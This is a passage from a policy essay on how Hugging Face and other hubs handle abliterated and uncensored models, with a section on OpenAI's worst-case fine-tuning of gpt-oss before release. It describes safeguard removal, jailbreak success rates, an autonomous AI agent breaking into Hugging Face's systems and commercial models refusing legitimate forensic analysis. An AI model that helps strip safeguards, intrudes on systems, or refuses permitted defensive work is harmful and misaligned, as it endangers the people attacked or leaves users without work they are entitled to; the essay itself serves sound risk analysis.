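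If Hugging Face does act on stated purpose, uploaders can easily avoid enforcement by saying less about what a model is for. They could remove three words from a model's name without making the model any safer. GitHub takes nearly the opposite approach to security research that could also help attackers. It recommends that project owners clearly describe potentially harmful content in the documentation. When it restricts content, it tries to contact the owners, keeps the restriction temporary where feasible and offers an appeal. GitHub's rules still require judgement, but they don't give people a reason to hide what a project is for.

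### Deepfake models and malware

Hugging Face has had to deal with other uploads that many people wanted it to remove, and its speed has varied a great deal.

In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would ban models made to depict real people, after pressure from payment processors. Its users organised on Discord to save the models and reupload them elsewhere. By July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* had traced more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The same month Transformer sent the company the addresses of models for making sexual deepfakes, including deepfakes of teenage celebrities. Hugging Face removed only some of these models, according to an update to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, although they clearly fell under the policy's restrictions on sexual content.

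A year later the research group AI Forensics tested popular image-editing tools on the site. Stan (2026) reported in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that seven of the top nine would undress a woman in a photograph in response to a plain request. The group found moderation on only 3 percent of tools, a figure that must come from a larger sample than those nine. Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content.

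The tools AI Forensics tested were Spaces, small applications that visitors use on Hugging Face's own site. The lack of moderation is harder to excuse there because Hugging Face could put a filter on a Space, whereas it can't see the requests when somebody downloads an abliterated model and runs it at home.

Hugging Face responds faster to malware. In November 2026 it took only days to disable five repositories that carried it. The company also looks for malware before anyone complains. According to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, the company's partner Protect AI scans models for malicious code, and users can see the results before they download.

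Ease of detection does not explain this pattern. Abliterated models are much easier to find than some malware because most people who share them want others to know what they are. Heise's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious models, compressed in an unusual way, that the site's scanners failed to flag. Both used pickle, a Python format that can run code when a user opens the file.

Press attention explains some removals. Hugging Face removed some of the deepfake models of 2025 after a journalist sent it links to them, but it left others up. Audnai's model was removed about a month before Stokel-Walker's article appeared, so the article can't have caused the removal. The article also lists several similar models that were still online.

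Illegality matters, but it can't be the whole explanation either. Many countries punish people who make or share sexual images of someone without consent, yet models for making such images stayed on the site for a long time. The law is clearer on the images than on the models. An abliterated language model is in a weaker legal position than those image models only if someone can show that publishing it breaks a law, and most of the time nobody has tried.

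The best explanation is probably how easily a moderator can show that the file itself breaks a rule. A repository that infects the people who open it harms Hugging Face's own users, whatever its uploader intended. A model that can produce a fake nude or ransomware harms someone only after another person chooses to use it that way, so the moderator has to decide how likely that is and whether the model's other uses justify keeping it.

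### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2024), by Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale, examines how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai handle disputed models. It argues that AI systems are unusually hard for a platform to govern because a model can both contain content and serve as an open-ended tool.

Model weights are harder to moderate than a threatening post, because a moderator can't tell by reading them whether the model can write ransomware. The moderator would have to run the model and ask it for ransomware, and the result would depend on how the request was worded. Even if the model complied, that wouldn't settle whether to remove it, because a penetration tester might want the same capability.

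A simple rule against models that do not refuse would save Hugging Face some of this work but cause other problems. Developers often publish base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained to refuse. The rule would ban these too, unless Hugging Face could explain why a model that never learned to refuse is more acceptable than an edited one. It would also ban copies that safety researchers share. Uploaders would stop using the tags, so the models that remained would be harder to count and study.

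The number of uploads makes any rule difficult to apply. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models. The roughly 6,500 tagged models in July 2026 were about 0.2 percent of that. Testing each tagged model for dangerous abilities would be a large job, but searching for the ones that advertise ransomware would not. The general difficulty of moderating models is therefore a poor excuse for leaving up the dealignai model.

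### The case for hosting

Weidmann, Heretic's developer, told Stokel-Walker that abliteration only "turns a model into an answering machine." On this view, the model has no purpose of its own, and users are responsible for what they do with its answers. Weidmann also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on Stokel-Walker's findings. Weidmann has an obvious interest in this being true, and download counts can't confirm it.

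Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey and a critic of the hub, accepts part of the argument. He acknowledges that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities and that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves. If so, a ban would hinder those criminals less than it would hinder defenders who would rather download a finished model than make one.

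One argument for keeping abliterated models on a public hub is that researchers can download them, measure what they will do and compare them with the originals. A ban can also push models to other sites. After the Civitai ban, thousands of models moved to Hugging Face within weeks. Hugging Face has a content policy and someone to receive complaints, but the next site might have neither.

Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 provided an argument about refusals. On 16 July the company disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？* (华, 2026) gives a detailed account of the disclosure. The attacker exploited two weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed datasets, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company found no sign that the attacker had tampered with public models.

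To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face's analysts had to go through a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first tried leading commercial AI services, but the analysis required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The analysts then ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM 5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. The model helped them finish in hours a job that would usually take days, and running it locally kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

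The story spread quickly. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) presented American guardrails in its headline as an obstacle to defence, and SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) did much the same with the commercial models' refusal. In *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a guide on Hugging Face's blog, Boudier (2026) advised other companies to set up an open model before they needed one. Hugging Face first said it did not know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted one. In *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, Shen (2026) later reported that the attack came from OpenAI models.

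This is good evidence that overcautious safeguards can hurt defenders at a bad moment, but much weaker evidence for hosting abliterated models. The detailed account describes GLM 5.2 only as an open-weight model and doesn't mention any change to its refusals. If the analysts used the original, as seems likely, an ordinary open-weight model was enough. The safeguards that hindered them also belonged to commercial services and may have included separate filters, which abliteration doesn't remove.

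A defender of hosting could reply that Hugging Face was lucky in its choice of model. Another open-weight model might have refused the same requests, and a team in the middle of an attack has no time to remove a model's refusals. That is a reasonable argument for security teams to keep an abliterated model ready, but they can do so without a public hub offering one to everybody.

### The case against hosting

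Woodward calls the collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Woodward objects mainly to its scale, since a popular site offers ready-made copies to people who would never make their own. Woodward suggests that "there needs to be some conversations with the likes of Hugging Face", but does not demand a ban.

Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, reportedly goes further, arguing that the possible benefits of models without safeguards do not outweigh the risks and that whoever releases such a model loses control of it. The loss of control is hard to dispute, but whether the risks outweigh the benefits depends on how much harm the models do, and nobody has good figures for that.

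George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told Stokel-Walker that abliterated models were "certainly problematic". He worries that people with bad intentions can now get very capable systems with no guardrails, because open-weight models are nearly as good as the best closed ones. Kurtz has a commercial reason to stress the danger, since CrowdStrike sells protection against such people, but open-weight models have indeed improved.

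GLM-5.3 shows why the argument has become more urgent. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests for Anthropic, the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. It also reports that simple techniques got past the original model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. This means a dangerous model is available to anyone, but also that an abliterated copy adds less than it would if the original refused reliably. The copy mostly adds convenience, since its user doesn't have to keep finding prompts that work. That matters when an attacker wants an AI agent to carry out thousands of steps without stopping at a refusal.

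Access gates do little to address these worries. Audnai's surviving GLM-5.3 is gated, but on Hugging Face the uploader normally decides who gets access, and an uploader who advertises a model as unrestricted has little reason to turn people away.

Andrew Arditi, who led the 2024 research on refusal, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." According to 何, Arditi would like to find a middle path between models that developers control completely and models with nearly every restriction removed. People could then customise a model without removing all its safeguards. For example, a security team might get a model that analyses malware freely but still refuses to help with a chemical weapon.

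This would meet many of the legitimate needs that Weidmann describes, and Hugging Face could encourage it by treating narrow edits more leniently than broad ones. However, abliterated models are already available for free, so a partly restricted version would appeal to careful organisations but to almost no one who wants the restrictions gone.

Both sides have a point, but they are often arguing about different models. The research and over-refusal arguments support hosting some models with weakened refusals, perhaps many. They do little to justify hosting a model whose makers advertise that it can write working ransomware. Hugging Face could remove such models under its existing policy, and if it did so consistently and gave a reason each time, researchers would lose very little.

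### Nvidia's purchase

Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The deal has not closed. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gave the first half of 2027 as the expected closing date, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported the same target on 4 December.

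Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would remain open and keep supporting open-weight models "from every model builder". He was reassuring developers who feared that Nvidia would favour its own models and chips. Taken literally, his promise also covers people like Audnai, though he probably wasn't thinking of them.

There is no sign so far that Nvidia's deal to buy Hugging Face has changed moderation. The content policy was the same in late October as before the announcement, and Hugging Face removed Audnai's model while it was still independent. Moderation may become stricter once Nvidia owns the site, because a large public company has more to lose from headlines about ransomware. But Nvidia also sells the chips that people use to run open-weight models, so it has a strong commercial reason to keep developers on the site happy.

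## Copies, Ollama and the limits of removing an account

When Hugging Face removes an abliterated model, other accounts may still offer copies of it. Most are compressed, storing the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model can run on an ordinary computer. In September 2026, 10a Labs published the most detailed count of such copies so far. The count covers all uncensored models, not only abliterated ones.

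10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected about 30 percent as false matches. That left 12,360 repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026, including 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies. Most of the rest were merges, which combine the weights of several models. Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions against human judgement, so the counts have an unknown margin of error.

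The number of originals published each month rose from about 89 in the 22 months before Heretic's release to about 338 in the four and a half months after it. The number of accounts publishing originals grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. About half of Heretic's users published more than one model, whereas at least two thirds of the people who used further training published only one.

Heretic probably doesn't explain the whole increase. People used it for about 54 percent of the originals in early 2026, or roughly 180 a month. The remaining originals, more than 150 a month, are still well above the old total of 89. Some of those may be Heretic models too, because a fifth of all originals have no information about how their makers removed the refusals.

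### What a removal takes away

Each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average, so a hub that deleted only the original would typically leave two or three copies online. For popular models it would leave far more. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of the 192 originals by huihui-ai, the most copied producer, or about nine per original. One model that the company Venice.ai commissioned had 73 copies.

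Removing an account that makes copies has a larger effect. Three accounts made 52 percent of the copies: mradermacher with 2,905, Triangle104 with 936 and RichardErkhov with 364. If Hugging Face closed all three, 3,959 copies would remain, slightly more than one per original. The originals would also remain, so anyone could compress them again.

These figures count repositories, and one model can have several. Triangle104's *Llama* collection listed an abliterated Llama 3.1 8B six times, at six levels of precision. If Triangle104 did this for every model, its 936 repositories held only 156 different models. In RichardErkhov's *Join the force*, a discussion on Hugging Face, mradermacher mentions keeping about two repositories per model, which would mean that account held around 1,450 different models. The average of 2.4 therefore exaggerates how well other accounts back up a model, because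 all the versions under one account disappear if that account is removed.

Action by a single developer would also leave most uncensored models available. Llama derivatives make up about 30 percent of the uncensored models that 10a Labs counted, so even if Meta had followed its notice to Heretic with successful complaints against all of them, about 70 percent would have stayed up. Chinese models, mostly Alibaba's Qwen, grew from 1 percent of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 to around half from spring 2025 onward.

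### Triangle104's disappearance

Triangle104's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face some time after 10a Labs finished collecting its data in March 2026. 10a Labs does not establish who removed them or why. Hugging Face may have closed the account, or the owner may have deleted it. Users do sometimes delete their own work. In December 2024, for example, nyuuzyou (2024) announced on the site that they had removed old models and datasets because of storage limits.

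In March 2026 Triangle104's profile showed ordinary models from Microsoft and Alibaba alongside a collection titled "Uncensored". If Hugging Face closed the account, it acted much more broadly than it did against Audnai, who lost only one of their models.

10a Labs writes that Triangle104's 936 copies "continue to persist as downstream copies across the ecosystem". The account's own repositories are gone, so this can only mean that other people still have the same models. 10a Labs does not report searching for them after the removal. It measured how widely people had copied uncensored models before the removal and inferred from this that the models survived.

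It is plausible that copies of Triangle104's models survived the removal of its account. concedo's *GGUFDumps*, a repository under a different account, had a compressed copy of the same abliterated Llama 3.1 8B that Triangle104 offered. But that listing predates the removal, so it shows only that the model had been copied, not that the copy survived. There is better evidence from after Meta's notice, when Featherless still offered one of the Heretic project's Llama models after the project had withdrawn them. A proper test would be to list every model Triangle104 hosted and search for each one now, which nobody seems to have done.

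Copies on other sites are harder for Hugging Face to remove. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched five other hubs for 11,598 uncensored models they had identified on Hugging Face. They found 3,826 on at least one hub, including 2,473 on OpenCSG and 1,670 on ModelScope, both Chinese. Some hubs mirror Hugging Face, but they did not test whether a mirror keeps a model after the original page disappears.

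A newer site, Pirate Face, aims to make removal impossible. Its *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers open models through torrents, a form of file sharing in which users store the files and pass pieces to one another. The listings include a Qwen model made with Heretic. No hub could end a torrent by closing an account, but a torrent stops working when nobody shares the file any more, so the promise that such files "can never be taken down" is too strong.

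### The narrowest point in the chain

10a Labs calls the accounts that make compressed copies the bottleneck in the supply of uncensored models. Most of the 1,055 or more producers have published only one model, so a hub acting against producers would have to deal with many of them. But a few accounts do most of the compressing because they have automated it. One of them, mradermacher, takes requests, and its public queue has drawn roughly 3,000 discussions.

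No hub is known to have closed one of these accounts to reduce the supply. One reason may be that the accounts also serve people who want ordinary models. In Tralalabs' *Quant dis one plsss*, a user asked mradermacher to compress HRM-Text-1B, a small model with nothing in its name about missing refusals. RichardErkhov has published more than 26,000 models, and 364 of them, about 1.4 percent, are uncensored copies. (10a Labs puts the share at 6 percent, which doesn't match its own totals.) A hub could delete only the uncensored copies, but it would need a rule against them, and Hugging Face has not enforced one.

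Hugging Face could use storage limits to act without judging any model's refusals. Its *Storage limits* promises a large amount of free space for public repositories and mentions measures against abuse. In the discussion that nyuuzyou started, one uploader reported being almost 5,000 times over a one-terabyte limit and still uploading more without trouble. Hugging Face was apparently storing about five petabytes for this person. It could ask large accounts to pay or to stop storing uncensored models, though users might reasonably object if it used a storage rule to settle a dispute about content.

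Closing the biggest accounts that compress models would probably inconvenience casual users for only some weeks or months, until somebody else set up a similar service. Few accounts do this work because few are needed, and the tools are free. Lin and colleagues note that people can even use a compression service on Hugging Face itself. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) describes how TheBloke, once a leading source of compressed models, became less active. Other accounts now supply them in large numbers.

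### Ollama and easy installation

Ollama is a program that downloads a model from its own online library and runs it on the user's computer with a single command. 10a Labs argues that this convenience affects how people use uncensored models more than the number of models available does.

Its evidence comes from 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. Developers were creating about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, months before Heretic, as Ollama's library was maturing. The instructions for 43 percent of the applications mention Ollama, while 14 percent mention a direct download from Hugging Face.

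The choice of models fits this explanation. The Dolphin family, which the developer Eric Hartford makes mainly by further training, powers 30 percent of the applications, and Ollama's library includes it by default. huihui-ai's models have 1,800 copies but power only 109 applications, or about 7 percent. But they appear in some of the most popular projects, so counting applications understates their reach.

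The timing is weaker evidence. Many kinds of AI application multiplied during 2025, and 10a Labs gives no comparable figures for applications built on ordinary models, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth was due to Ollama and how much to that general increase.

Sokhansanj reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about compressed copies. They made up 47.5 percent of the repositories in that study but only 10.1 percent of downloads, from which Sokhansanj infers that people mostly use uncompressed models. The download figure is hard to believe because, by Sokhansanj's own count, mradermacher, an account that specialises in compressed copies, had 21.5 percent of downloads. Sokhansanj identified compressed copies by their labels, so probably missed many whose labels were incomplete, and didn't count downloads from Ollama.

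### What Ollama, GitHub and ModelScope do about them

Ollama hosts uncensored models that users upload, and it also offers one in its own library. That model, *llama2 uncensored*, is a version of Llama 2 by George Sung and Jarrad Hope, and people had downloaded it 168,000 times by 2024. Ollama attached Meta's acceptable-use policy, which lists forbidden uses, even though the model was trained not to refuse them. In its *Terms of Service*, Ollama warns users not to rely on AI outputs for critical decisions without checking them, but this is ordinary advice about errors and has little to do with refusals.

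GitHub mostly hosts code, so its rules affect tools and applications more than models. When the Financial Times asked about Heretic, GitHub cited its distinction between support for active attacks and code with research value. That distinction allows a wide range of projects. 10a Labs found a project on GitHub called "BLACKHATGOD Master Hacker GPT", with 201 stars (GitHub's version of likes), and a malware generator by the same developer. Both ran on a Dolphin model. The hacking tool may still be legal to publish, but the malware generator is harder to defend as research.

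Alibaba runs ModelScope, which operates under Chinese law. Sokhansanj writes that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models there. If so, the regulation had not kept them out by July 2025, since Lin and colleagues found uncensored models among those they had collected from ModelScope by then. Chinese rules on AI also cover political content, so a regulator might care more about a model that criticises the Communist Party than about one that writes phishing emails.

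Lin and colleagues sent their findings to Hugging Face and the five other hubs. OpenCSG and WiseModel, another Chinese hub, thanked them and promised to improve their services. Neither promised to delete anything, and WiseModel had only one of the models. Lin and colleagues mention no commitment from ModelScope or Hugging Face. There is no public record of Ollama, GitHub or ModelScope removing a model because it lacked refusals.

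### Why the totals differ

Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories, Lin and colleagues found 11,598, and 10a Labs found 12,360. These totals can't be used to measure growth, because each study counted something different.

Sokhansanj searched names, tags and descriptions for terms such as "uncensored", "abliterated", "jailbreak" and "roleplay", up to September 2025. "Roleplay" would catch models that people built for storytelling without removing any refusals. A keyword search also misses uncensored models whose uploaders describe them in other words.

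Lin and colleagues also tried to find those. They built a graph linking 17,104 models to one another and to the datasets used to train them. They labelled some models and datasets by hand, then trained a neural network to label the rest from their descriptions and connections. A model trained on a dataset of toxic answers, for example, would probably count as uncensored even if its page never used the word. The network's labels for models matched the hand-made ones about 99 percent of the time.

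Lin and colleagues define an uncensored model as one without proper safeguards, whether or not anyone removed them. Their most downloaded example is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model with almost 20 million downloads, so those downloads don't show demand for models with their refusals removed. They identified only 548 models as abliterated, but they counted compressed copies of abliterated models separately, among 8,647 compressed models.

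The studies agree more closely on the share of copies than on the total number of models. Compressed copies made up about 75 percent of the models Lin and colleagues found and 66 percent of 10a Labs' repositories. This is the most reliable result in either study, because both found far more copies than originals using very different methods.

### What the studies say about misuse

Two of the studies tested whether models labeled uncensored comply with unsafe requests. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five originals. The modified models complied with 80.0 percent and the originals with 19.2 percent. (10a Labs cites 74.1 percent, from an earlier version of the paper.) Some of the requests were unsafe only under Chinese rules, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, so the rates don't measure danger alone. Lin and colleagues used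 55 harmful requests. The abliterated models in their sample answered 68 percent, and the models they came from answered 13 percent.

These results show that the models will answer harmful requests, but not whether people make such requests. The applications on GitHub are closer to evidence of use. 10a Labs classified 25 percent of them as explicitly malicious and the other 75 percent as ambiguous. It had no category for harmless applications, although 16 percent were tools for processing documents. Lin and colleagues had two people review 229 such applications and judged 14 (6 percent) malicious. All 14 were for role-play or storytelling that the study classes as "not safe for work". They included HitlerGPT, a chatbot that imitates Hitler and produces racist text. Most of the other applications had benign purposes.

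Lin and colleagues also identified 52 websites running on uncensored models, of which 37 offered role-play in the same category and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. They found 32 listings involving such models on three underground forums. Most advertised a service, but in others experienced users taught beginners to build their own. One listing shared code for a private "DarkGPT" meant to write malware.

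Private use of abliterated models is almost impossible to observe. NPR's investigation, published by WYSU (2026), contained only anecdotes about it. Several people on X said they had made pornography with the models, and someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about explosives for an attack on Trump Tower.

Some criminal services never needed an abliterated model. The sellers of WormGPT, a chatbot advertised to criminals in 2023, claimed it ran on GPT-J-6B, a base model from 2021 that nobody had trained to refuse.

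## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing a deliberately misused version before release

A developer cannot recall a model once copies have spread this widely, so if it expects people to remove the model's refusals, it has to study the consequences before release. In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Before the release, it trained versions of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible and tested them, and it kept those versions private.

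OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025 under Apache 2.0, with a short usage policy. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that "determined attackers could fine-tune them to bypass safety refusals". OpenAI's companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), explained that earlier developers had mostly checked how often the released model refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about a copy that somebody has changed.

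Wallace and colleagues cited three uncensored models already in circulation, including an abliterated DeepSeek derivative. Their paper is therefore good evidence that refusal removal changed how OpenAI prepared a release. But OpenAI had already told the US government in March 2024, three months before the paper by Arditi and colleagues, that tests of open-weight models should cover the ways people might modify them.

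### The postponement

OpenAI delayed the release twice. In June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it until later in the summer because of an unexpected research result. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he postponed it again so that OpenAI could run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, because it could not take the weights back once they were out.

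The model card does not mention either delay, so it is unclear which tests OpenAI ran in the extra weeks. It does show that OpenAI was still changing the assessment during the summer, adding two rival models to its comparisons partway through and revising some tests after outside experts criticised them.

### How OpenAI built the misused versions

OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. Few people who download abliterated models have anything like these resources. OpenAI chose a strong attacker to estimate an upper limit on how dangerous a modified version could be. If this attacker's version stayed below the danger threshold, one made with fewer resources probably would too.

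OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The resulting model behaves much like an abliterated copy, but it may be slightly more capable, because abliteration can damage a model and OpenAI tuned its training to avoid that.

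OpenAI then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. It trained the biology version to search the web and gave it practice on specialist material, including diagnosing mistakes in laboratory procedures, where early versions had been furthest behind human experts. It trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find hidden text. OpenAI kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions.

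For comparison, OpenAI tested its closed model o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In the biology tests, it used a version of o3 without refusals so that refusals would not distort the comparison of the models' capabilities.

Finally, OpenAI judged the results against the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The framework also covers AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for this but did not train a special version, because it considered the model far from the threshold.

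### What the tests found

| Test | Human comparison | Worst-case gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions about biological threats | Experts: about 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Little-known practical knowledge in biology | Consensus of experts: 80% | Below the consensus, about level with o3 |
| Errors in published lab procedures | Strong experts: 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
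| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | Strong experts: 36.4% | Below the experts and o3 |
| Professional hacking puzzles | None | 3 points below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | None | 0% without hints |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, concluded that even the worst-case versions did not reach High in either field.

The first row is the most useful for judging abliterated models. The released gpt-oss scored zero on those questions because it refused to answer them. After extra training and the removal of refusals, it exceeded the approximate expert score. A developer that tested only the released version would have recorded a zero even though the model contained a good deal of knowledge about the subject. Most of the other biology tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones, so refusals made little difference to the scores.

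They made no difference to the hacking scores either. The original model never refused a hacking challenge, perhaps because the challenges are legitimate exercises. Training on them improved the scores only slightly, within the margin of error. The worst-case model had a web browser but didn't try to use it in 74 percent of attempts. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early on promising approaches.

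Repeated attempts would have helped an attacker somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional set. Someone searching downloaded software for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk discovery. These results also date from 2025, and a year later GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own, so a developer could not assume that OpenAI's reassuring result held for a newer model.

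The worst-case model was roughly as capable as o3 in practical biology knowledge, and the small differences between their scores mean little. It beat o3 by one point in the paper, but o3 came first in the model card. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind. The paper and the model card may disagree because the paper used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card used the released one.

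A more serious doubt is whether OpenAI found the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training material was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. Their tools were also simple, and a better-designed system might have produced better results with the same model. They tried several other ways to improve the hacking scores, but none added more than four points. This makes a large hidden ability less likely but does not rule one out.

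OpenAI had also removed some hazardous biology material from the training data, but a comparison with its closed model o4-mini suggested that the filtering had little effect.

The worst-case tests covered only severe harms. People can also use an abliterated copy for harassment, fraud or sexual stories about children, but OpenAI reported results on these subjects only for models with their refusals intact. In its harder set of test conversations, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe output 96.7 percent of the time on sexual content involving minors and 81.7 percent of the time on violent wrongdoing. An abliterated copy could score much worse. OpenAI may have thought this too obvious to measure, but as a result the assessment supports a claim about catastrophic harm and not about more common kinds of misuse.

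### What the outside reviewers said

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. It gave them a draft of the paper, private details of the training data and a one-hour question session. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent.

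OpenAI's substantial changes included adding training data on faulty lab procedures, replacing an outdated virology test and creating a new test from procedures that scientists had used but never put online. The new test matters because a model may do well on published procedures just by remembering them.

OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations. One was to let the model make several attempts at each step and choose the best, across all the tests. OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little benefit from doing more. Another was to combine open and closed models, using the open one wherever the closed one refused. OpenAI replied that this would reveal little because its closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions. They did rarely refuse them, but that shows how poorly the questions represent a real attacker, who would turn to an uncensored model when a closed one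 refused.

The third was to stop using ProtocolQA, the test on published lab procedures, to decide whether a model had reached High. The reviewers thought it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it because it measured something the other tests did not. METR (2025) explains that the choice was important because o3 had beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. OpenAI's view that both o3 and gpt-oss were below High may have depended heavily on this one test.

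Outsiders can't check how heavily, because OpenAI has not published the scores that would put a model at High. When METR asked, the company first described a "holistic process" and later said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Setting a threshold in advance stops a company from changing it after seeing a result it dislikes, but if the threshold is secret, the public has to trust that the company did not change it.

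METR was otherwise fairly positive. It considered five of its six urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth, on the thresholds, partly addressed. METR noted that OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and that METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its public account. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

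The review also left out what others might do with derivatives of gpt-oss. If a biology company retrained gpt-oss extensively for its own research and published the result, somebody could then abliterate that more capable model. OpenAI's assumptions excluded this case, and METR was not asked to examine it.

### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. Its marginal risk is the extra harm a misuser could do with the model compared with what they could do without it. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because it could not fix an open-weight model afterwards.

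The argument is reasonable, because withholding a model does little to stop misuse when an equally capable one is already available, and it deprives everyone else of the model's benefits. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of the original gpt-oss. The worst-case version did somewhat better, and Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add a small amount of biological risk.

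OpenAI's comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to rival models. OpenAI gave the worst-case version of gpt-oss special training and a browser, but did not train the rival models in the same way. A determined attacker could improve those models too, so the real gap may have been smaller than the measured one.

The baseline can rise a long way when many developers reason like this in turn. Suppose that a test of dangerous skills runs from 0 to 100, that serious danger begins at 60, and that the best open-weight model scores 40. Each developer publishes only if its model, trained for the worst case, scores no more than 5 points above the best one available. The first publishes a model that scores 45, the second 50, the third 55 and the fourth 60. Public models have then reached the point of serious danger, even though every developer followed the rule.

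Wallace and colleagues anticipated this problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. In the example, a ceiling just below 60 would stop the fourth release, however little it added. OpenAI considered both marginal and absolute risk when it decided to release gpt-oss, with High as the ceiling.

A ceiling is harder to defend once one developer has broken it. If a fifth developer ignores it and publishes a model at 65, the others can argue that releasing their own models at 65 would add nothing. By holding back, they would lose customers and might protect very few people. But if developers expect to be excused once a competitor goes first, the ceiling gives weak protection, because it lasts only until the least cautious developer breaks it.

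The open-weight models available for comparison changed while OpenAI was assessing gpt-oss. SecureBio compared the worst-case gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, then the most capable open-weight model available, and found that gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out soon afterwards, and OpenAI tested them itself and concluded that they were competitive with the worst-case gpt-oss in biology. Within weeks, the case for releasing gpt-oss had become stronger, even though the model was no safer.

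Models with equal scores can also differ in how many people are able to run them. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 have several times as many parameters and need much more hardware. Wallace and colleagues list ease of use among the factors their scores do not capture.

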